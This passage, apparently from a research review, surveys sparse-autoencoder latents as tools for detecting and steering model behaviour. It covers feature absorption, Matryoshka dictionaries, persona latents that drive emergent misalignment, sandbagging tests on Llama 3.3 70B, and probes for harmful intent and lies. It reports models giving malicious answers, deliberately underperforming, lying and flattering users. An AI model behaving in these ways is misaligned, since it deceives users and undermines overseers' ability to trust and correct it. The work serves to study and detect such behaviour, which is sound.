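Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) avoid the second problem in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders. They require the absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the letter's direction in the activation, instead of measuring the effect on the answer. The later paper, *SAEBench* (2025), also counts partial absorption. If absorbing latents supply three units of the direction and the main latent supplies one, the word scores 75%.

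These rates are all for spelling. Many common words have their own latent, and each word has exactly one first letter, so absorption can occur in many places. The rate for deception could be quite different, and measuring it would require a reliable deception probe.

The gaps look arbitrary to a user because they depend on which other latents the dictionary contains. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. The general latent's catalogue page wouldn't show these gaps.

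A general latent for deception could similarly fail to fire on insider trading if the dictionary had a separate latent for dishonest trades. This might explain why the "deception and betrayal" latent rarely fired in DeLeeuw and colleagues' experiments, but they didn't look for a latent that had absorbed the missing cases.

### Different dictionaries, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only subdivide the latents of smaller ones. If they did, a researcher could begin with a small dictionary and look up the details later. The test, called stitching, inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for GPT-2 Small. If an inserted latent improved the reconstruction, it contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller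 dictionary already had that information, which was now being added twice.

Larger dictionaries had some latents that closely matched those in smaller dictionaries and some that did not. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's error was about 22% higher on text where this latent fired than on other text. Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests they combined concepts rather than dividing them.

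Leask and colleagues investigated these combinations with a meta-SAE, a second autoencoder like the one in Levinson's method. It rebuilt the direction of each of 49,152 latents from about four of 2,304 parts. Besides the Einstein latent described in the previous section, it divided a latent for rugby into parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

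When GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about as large as the set of parts. Whether a concept has one latent or several therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. But the parts captured only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so many latents probably contain something the parts don't.

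Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximise total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

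By this definition, only 42% of latents were shared in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. On average, though, latents that appeared in more dictionaries had better labels.

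How much autoencoders disagree depends on their type. ReLU autoencoders shared more latents than ones that keep a fixed number active, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because it is worst when few latents can fire, but the overlap fell as more were allowed to fire.

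A failed search in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent a behaviour. A dictionary trained from different starting weights could contain a suitable latent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same random seed, so finding similar latents in several of them is weaker confirmation than if the seeds had differed.

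### Four concepts with known answers

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how concepts and latents correspond when the concepts are known in advance. They used grammatical rules to generate about 380,000 sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment, and subject area. They then trained several types of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

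A classifier learned to predict each concept from the latents, which showed how important each latent was for each concept. From this they calculated two scores:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij} \qquad\qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i q_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

$D_i$ is the disentanglement of latent *i*, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of the latent's importance that is for concept *j*. $D_i$ is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all four. $C_j$ is the completeness of concept *j*, and $q_{ij}$ is the share of the concept's importance that comes from latent *i*. $C_j$ is 1 if all of the importance comes from a single latent and 0 if every latent contributes equally. The logarithm's base is the number of concepts for *D* and the number of latents for *C*. For example, a concept divided equally among ten latents in a dictionary of 100 has a completeness of 0.5.

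Every type of autoencoder had high disentanglement, meaning that most latents were useful for only one concept, but low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a classifier generally stopped helping after about ten. This pattern held even when the researchers made two concepts strongly correlated in the training data.

The high disentanglement doesn't rule out polysemantic latents. A latent that responds to both the past tense and knitting patterns would get a perfect score, because knitting isn't one of the four concepts. Some of the low completeness may be natural, since a subject area that can be news, science, fantasy or something else would be hard to represent with one latent.

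High disentanglement also failed to predict the effects of steering. When Mueller and colleagues steered the top latent for a concept, that concept changed on average only 0.25 to 0.84 times as much as the unrelated concepts did in total, depending on the model and autoencoder. They had expected the unrelated concepts to stay roughly the same.

### A shovel and a yellow shovel

Small changes in wording can also change which latents represent a concept. Bolik and colleagues compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that add up to five adjectives. Between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun typically switched off, and the share grew as they added adjectives. They had expected the "shovel" latents to stay active when "yellow" was added, with some new ones for "yellow", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

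Absorption could produce this result if a more specific latent replaced a general one. But the pattern was similar in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, so it can't be the whole explanation. Bolik and colleagues also applied the same dictionary to activations from earlier layers. About 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in earlier layers, so the model may have used that information before the layer where the latent was missing.

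Most of the latents that stopped firing on the noun were close to their firing threshold rather than strongly suppressed. A small change in the activation could switch some of them off, and the loss rate doesn't distinguish between barely active and very active latents. A detector that counts only strong activations might be more stable. Although the study covers only adjectives, it gives a good reason to test a candidate latent on several wordings of the same lie.

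### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues designed a type of autoencoder that makes absorption more costly during training. They named it after Russian nesting dolls because it contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Their version for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole set. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

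$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. Suppose the latent for words that start with S is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary can't represent the word's first letter, and its error increases. The later latent can't reduce this error because it isn't in the smallest dictionary. Absorption can still occur between two latents that first appear in the same dictionary.

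With an average of 40 latents active, this design did much better than a standard one of the same size (called BatchTopK), at a modest cost:

| | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | About 50% longer | – |

In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a general latent for female names that still fired on both.

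Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of their eight measures. The advantage was clearest in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and may disappear in much smaller ones. Absorption got worse as the dictionary grew in all the other designs they tested.

Rankings like these can change with the details of training. In the first version of the benchmark, ReLU autoencoders seemed to have less absorption than other types. After the researchers improved the training method, ReLU autoencoders had the most. The researchers think the earlier result occurred because many of the latents never fired.

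Matryoshka autoencoders solve only part of the problem. Adjectives switched off many of their latents, as in other dictionaries, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design doesn't ensure that useful latents recur across training runs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* tested another alternative, a transcoder with a direct connection from input to output. It had less absorption than an ordinary autoencoder at layers 10 and 14 of Gemma 2 2B but twice as much at layer 18.

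### Choosing a size or searching for groups

A researcher who can't train a new autoencoder can choose one with a smaller dictionary, where splitting and absorption are less common. But a smaller dictionary will lack latents for some concepts and, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes, mix concepts that occur together.

The number of active latents involves a similar compromise. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in Gemma Scope dictionaries with few active latents, and low precision and high recall in those with many. Average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best setting also varied by letter, and no dictionary did as well as the probe. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task, which takes little work when a catalogue already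 has them.

The researcher can also search for a group of latents. After finding the best latent, they can rank the others using only the examples of the behaviour that it misses. For the letter L in one dictionary, adding a second latent raised F1 by roughly 0.08, because one latent covered lowercase letters and the other covered capitals. For N, further latents added almost nothing. In the invented deception example, the ten parts together would catch 800 of the 1,000 deceptive replies with at most 20 false positives, which is better than the original latent.

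Each latent added to the group can bring more false positives, so the final group needs testing on new examples. A latent that has absorbed part of a behaviour should be fairly precise, because absorption happens when the specific case nearly always involves the general concept. A latent for dishonest trades could therefore join a group for deception without adding many false positives, but a latent for trading in general would fire on honest trades too.

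Absorbed cases can also be very narrow. Adding the "short" latent restores only one word to the S group, and every other absorbed word needs its own latent. A behaviour that takes many rare forms could require a long list of latents, and the researcher would need examples of each form to find them.

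## Does a latent that marks a behaviour also produce it?

A latent can detect a behaviour well without helping cause it. Suppose whatever makes a model lie also makes its language more formal. A latent for formal language would then fire on most of its lies, but switching the latent off would change only the tone. A monitor could still use this latent, at least until further training made the lies less formal. Someone who wants to prevent the lies needs a latent that helps produce them, and finding one requires changing a latent's activity and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

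### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model runs. If the behaviour becomes more common, extra activity in that direction can produce it. Ablation sets the latent's activity to zero, or to its average, in cases where the behaviour would otherwise occur. If the behaviour stops, it depended on the latent in those cases.

Steering and ablation can give different results. If a dictionary has split a behaviour across two latents and either is enough to produce it, steering with each one works but ablating only one changes nothing. Steering can also succeed with a latent that normally plays no part in the behaviour. For example, forcing a pirate latent on might make a model endorse robbery, but that wouldn't explain why another model endorses robbery in plain English.

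Researchers also steer negatively, by subtracting the direction. Unlike ablation, this can change the activations even where the latent was silent.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

A model that receives further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then searched for latents that might explain it, using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for the model's middle layer:

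1. They compared each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten strongest latents.

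GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how evil they were, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Refusals and incoherent, absurd or off-topic answers had their own categories. The limit on incoherence matters because steering hard enough with almost any latent will make a model's answers incoherent.

The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", fires most in ordinary text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Conversely, subtracting the ten latents' directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The researchers chose the latents and measured their effect on the same 44 prompts, which probably makes the reported increases somewhat too high.

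The latents are numbered by how much their activity had increased. The toxic persona latent is number 10, and none of the other nine important latents is in the top 30. The ranking therefore helped narrow down 2.1 million latents, but a researcher who tested only the first few would have missed all ten.

The toxic persona latent is also a good detector. Its peak activation distinguished prompts that tell a model to adopt a transgressive character from ordinary instructions with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. But it produces only some kinds of misconduct. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase factual errors, which steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire could cause.

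### Latents that only restore good behaviour

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. Adding back the latent with the largest drop reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. This latent is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and its top examples in web text are instructions and explanations.

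Subtracting many of the best restoring latents from the original model did little to misalign it. A researcher who tested these latents only by trying to cause misalignment would have discarded most of them.

A latent can also affect a behaviour without representing it. For example, Hua recounts that when Anthropic suppressed latents related to evaluations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned responses sometimes increased.

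### Estimating an effect from gradients

Comparing two models requires a similar model without the behaviour, and the latents that change most between them may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead estimates each latent's effect within a single model.

Let $L$ be the loss on a particular completion, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Let $\mathbf{a}_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the latent's direction, with length 1. The product $\mathbf{a}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ is the amount of that direction in the activation. To find out how much it contributed, a researcher could replace this amount with its average and see how much the loss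 rises:

$$\Delta L = L(\bar{\mathbf{a}}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) - L(\mathbf{a}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

This would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents. A cheaper way is to treat the loss as a straight line between the two amounts, so that its change is the slope times the distance. If $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, the slope along the latent's direction is $\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. The distance is $(\bar{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{a}_t)\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. Multiplying them and moving the minus sign to the front gives the attribution:

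$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

One forward and one backward pass are enough to calculate this for all the latents. For example, if the amount is 5, its average is 1 and the slope is −0.1, the attribution is 0.4. Replacing the amount with its average would multiply the completion's probability by about $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67.

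The estimate fails when the slope changes between the actual value and the average. Suppose the completion's probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the amount of the latent's direction, and that $s$ is 5 here and −1 on average. At 5, the probability is 99.3% and the curve is almost flat, so the slope of the loss is only −0.0067. Multiplying this by the change of −6 gives an attribution of 0.04. But replacing 5 with −1 would actually reduce the probability to 27% and raise the loss by 1.31, over 30 times the estimate. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two values, would largely correct this but takes more computation.

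The formula also leaves out the encoder, so a latent can receive a high attribution because its direction is present, even at tokens where the latent doesn't fire.

To focus on a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the prompt and subtract the same average for a second completion that doesn't show the behaviour. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The highest-ranked latent may therefore be just as active before a good answer as before a bad one, in which case its activation wouldn't help predict which answer the model will give, even though the latent makes the bad one more likely.

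### The "provocative" latent

They tried this on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the second sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by difference in activation between that model and a separate aligned one. They then steered the misbehaving model away from the behaviour and the aligned model towards it, with GPT-5 as the grader.

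In both cases, more of the attribution latents worked than the activation latents, and their average effect was larger. Some of this advantage may come from the different examples used, because the attribution list used pairs of completions and the activation list used pairs of models. Ranking latents by their activity on the same completions would have been a closer comparison.

The same latent had the highest attribution in both studies and also the strongest steering effect. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the model in the misalignment study showed no misalignment before steering.

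The latent can cause both behaviours, but it doesn't seem specific to either. It activates most strongly on long political arguments, and the output tokens it promotes include "outrage", "unacceptable", "utterly" and "embrace". GPT-5 described the steered answers as provocative and incendiary, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. If it were used to detect misalignment, it would probably produce many false positives on heated newspaper columns.

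One possible explanation is that the latent makes answers more extreme, and each study measured a different consequence. An extreme answer about ruling the world is likely to sound malicious, while an extreme answer to someone with a dubious belief may endorse it without reservation. A researcher could check this by steering the model with the latent while it reviews a film or recommends a restaurant. If those answers also became extreme, it would be more accurate to call it a tone latent.

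### Replications in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found similar latents in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after training them on bad medical advice. Ablating ten latents (setting them to zero) at a single layer of each model significantly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them, so the models must have had other ways to produce them.

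Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the search to four models. They ranked latents by the difference in activity between a model trained on harmful answers and one trained on good answers in the same subject. From the top 200 in each subject, they picked those with relevant labels, such as manipulation or sarcasm. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200:

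| Model | Latents picked | Caused misalignment | Highest rate | Average, picked | Average, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 4.6% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.20% |

The percentages are the highest share of misaligned answers that each latent produced with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Labels were clearly useful, since random latents had almost no effect, but four in five of the latents with promising labels failed. A latent's position in the activity ranking did not predict how well it steered. The best latents for causing misalignment were not always good at removing it, and the top ones for Qwen and Gemma 2 did not remove it consistently across subjects.

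### Latents for the input and for the output

Some latents mostly respond to what is in the text, while others mostly influence what the model writes next. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score these two roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Both scores start from the 20 output tokens that a latent's direction promotes most.

The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly with the latent after the words "In my experience," and see how much more likely the listed tokens become:

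$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{original}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering hard with it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes the word "hair", and steering with it at a moderate strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

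High input scores were common in the first half of the model, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few latents had both. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but the persona latents came from these layers and steer well. This is probably because both scores depend on individual tokens, whereas a persona can affect an answer through many different words. A low output score is therefore only weak evidence that a latent doesn't produce a behaviour.

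### The dispute over AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) found that simpler methods steered models better than latents did. The benchmark tests whether a steered model can follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it brings in the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero.

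Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench chose its latents badly. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and then dropped latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Latents, as AxBench reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Latents, repeated without a filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
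| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

They report a gain of two to three times over the original results, but much of it comes from repeating the test. The filter itself raised their own unfiltered scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, whereas the other methods' averages include every concept. Filtering doesn't help a researcher whose target behaviour is one of the removed concepts.

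*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag with labels such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose firing best matched each tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sets of tags, the latents did about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but worse than prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference, so latents chosen only for detecting a concept often produced it too.

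Marking and producing are closely related for topics. A latent that fires on posts about baseball only has to make the model mention baseball to count as producing its topic. But a latent that fires on text about deception could meet the same standard by making the model discuss deception, without making it deceive anyone. That may be one reason steering labelled deception latents failed to control the lies in the snail game.

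A clear label is also a weak guide to steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders for three models and scored each on how well labels predicted its latents' activity and how well the latents steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token steered best, and when the researchers kept only those, the correlation fell to about zero. These figures compare whole autoencoders, so the relationship for individual latents could differ.

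### What random latents can do

Any large enough change to a model's activations will affect its output, so a steering result needs a comparison with irrelevant changes of the same size. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much this comparison matters in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They trained three models on invented clinical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each type of detail and each of three layers, they chose the latent that, when suppressed, made the memorised details least likely.

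Suppression appeared to work in 17 of the 36 cases. Only one case passed a stricter test, in which the effect had to be at least five times that of a random direction of the same size and the details also had to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The low pass rate is not very surprising, because a phone number is an exact string and almost any disturbance makes it less likely.

Random directions can be too weak a control, since most have little to do with the directions the model uses. In one case, the chosen latent had a larger effect than random directions, but 14 of 20 random latents from the same dictionary had even larger effects. In the successful case, which involved names in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, none of 20 random latents had an effect nearly as large as the chosen latent's. Suppressing the chosen latent also changed accuracy on three general tests by at most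 one percentage point, whereas accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points in two of the failed cases.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that the steering strength a latent needs depends partly on how many other latents have similar directions. Testing every latent at one fixed strength, as in OpenAI's first round of steering, could therefore miss some that would produce the behaviour at a different strength.

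The persona results are less open to the objection about general disturbance, because damaging a model at random rarely makes it give coherent, malicious answers. The objection is much stronger when damage alone could produce the result, as in *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small study posted on an online forum. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to get as many answers wrong as possible on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 latents from Goodfire's dictionary, five of them chosen because they were unrelated to the task.

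They report how much of the lost accuracy each latent recovered. The last column converts this back into accuracy:

| Change | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing "Random selection probability word problems" | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Suppressing "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability" (label shortened) | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Raising "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" | 21.8% | 25.0% |
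| Telling the model that this is not a test | 83.3% | 51.4% |

A latent for probability problems worked slightly better than the misrepresentation latent, and one for emoticons worked almost as well. If the researchers had tested only the misrepresentation latent, they might have concluded that it controlled sandbagging. All three latents may have just disrupted the model's attempt to choose wrong answers, leaving it to pick more or less at random, which gives about 25% accuracy on four-option questions. Steering the model without the instruction to fail would help to test this. If the latents only disrupt its choices, its accuracy should fall from 58.6% towards 25%.

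## Do several latents, or an ordinary probe, detect a behaviour better?

When a dictionary splits a behaviour over several latents, a group of them should detect it better than any single one. A researcher with labelled examples can also train a probe on the model's raw activations. In most comparisons so far, a group of latents does better than the best single latent, and a probe does at least as well as the group. But it is easier to find out what a classifier built on latents has learned, because people can read the latents' labels and example texts.

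### From single latents to a classifier

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use a typical method. They record every latent's activity at the last token of labelled examples and keep the *k* latents with the largest difference in means, in either direction. Logistic regression gives each of these latents a weight, and the classifier estimates the probability of the behaviour as

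$$P = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in I} w_i f_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $I$ is the set of chosen latents, $f_i$ is a latent's activity, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Weights can be negative, so one latent can correct another's mistakes. Suppose a latent for concealment has a weight of 1.5, a latent for fiction has a weight of −2, and the constant is −1:

| Reply | Concealment | Fiction | Sum | Probability |
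|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to a user | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Spy story | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 27% |

The concealment latent alone can't tell these replies apart.

A probe on raw activations uses the same formula, but with a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in the activation vector. The autoencoder computes its latents from that vector and loses some of its information, so latents can't add any. Their possible advantage is that a classifier with 16 meaningful inputs has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data than one with thousands. But choosing those 16 from a very large dictionary adds another risk of overfitting, because some latents may match the training labels by chance.

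### Anthropic's early advantage

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers that used latents with classifiers that used raw activations, on questions about biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic questions and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. On the synthetic sets, classifiers that used each latent's maximum over the prompt did about as well as those that used raw activations, or slightly better. On the human-written set, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet.

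The classifier on latents beat the one on raw activations most clearly when questions were in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or in encodings such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Its ROC-AUC on these questions was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. But its dictionary was trained on a mix that was 90% biology, which few public catalogues could match. The researchers present the work as preliminary and describe raw activations as a strong baseline.

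### 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this advantage was general. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a headline made the front page, and used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, picked the one that did best on validation examples, and scored it on separate test examples. They then repeated the process after adding classifiers trained on 16 or 128 latents to the candidates. A latent-based classifier did best on the validation examples in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

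They also tried conditions in which an ordinary probe should struggle: as few as two training examples, positives as rare as 5% of the data, or up to half of the training labels flipped. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. Almost every task did improve steadily as the number of latents, *k*, rose from 1 to 512.

For some tasks, one latent was nearly enough. A latent for living rooms had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test examples into French, it fell to 0.64, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. Latents can work across languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does, but a user couldn't tell from the living room latent's label that it doesn't.

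Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that Anthropic got a better result because it tested only one subject and may have used a weak comparison. Anthropic took the maximum of each latent over the prompt, and did the same for each number in the raw activation vector. This suits latents better, because a single raw number probably doesn't stand for one concept.

On 60 of the tasks, using the maximum raised the share that latents won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the raw probe a better way to combine tokens:

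$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

The probe learns one direction, $\mathbf{q}$, that determines how much each token counts, and another, $\mathbf{v}$, that measures the target concept at each token. When this probe was added to the comparison, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent benefit of latents had therefore come from using the whole text.

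### Harmful intent

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to a search for a behaviour. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make intent harder to detect from wording alone, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request.

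There were 4,046 training examples. Another 3,850 came from different collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks:

| Classifier | Similar examples | New kinds of example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | ROC-AUC of 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the raw probe |
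| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training set | Worse, though sometimes close |

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, with latents performing best on the new examples. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between latents and the raw probe.

A gap of 0.048 could make a very large difference for a rare behaviour. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. At 80% recall, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.999 would have a precision of about 79%, compared with about 1% for a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.95. These figures are only a rough guide, because real scores won't follow bell curves exactly.

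The result has several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the dictionary may represent the relevant concepts badly. The dictionary may also have equally good latents for the misleading cues in the data. The reconstruction probably loses some relevant information too, since even a probe on the whole reconstruction did worse on new examples. Latents could also hardly have beaten the raw probe in this test, because it was almost perfect.

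### Personal data and lies

Latents did better than simple probes in a commercial test. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to an AI agent. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained it on invented messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The classifier on latents kept much more of its recall on the real messages than the simple probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed it. A small language model trained for the task did as well as the latent classifier at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and better when partial matches counted.

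Goodfire suggests that its smaller dictionary may have helped by splitting concepts less, and that the change from invented to real data was larger than in earlier studies. Goodfire also classified individual tokens rather than whole prompts. Whether a token belongs to a phone number is much closer to what latents usually represent than whether a user means harm.

For lies, the evidence comes from July 2026. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They used either the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B or the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary, and tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. These are the ROC-AUCs for logistic regression, where 0.5 is chance:

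| What the model lies about | Raw activations | Latents | Raw, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
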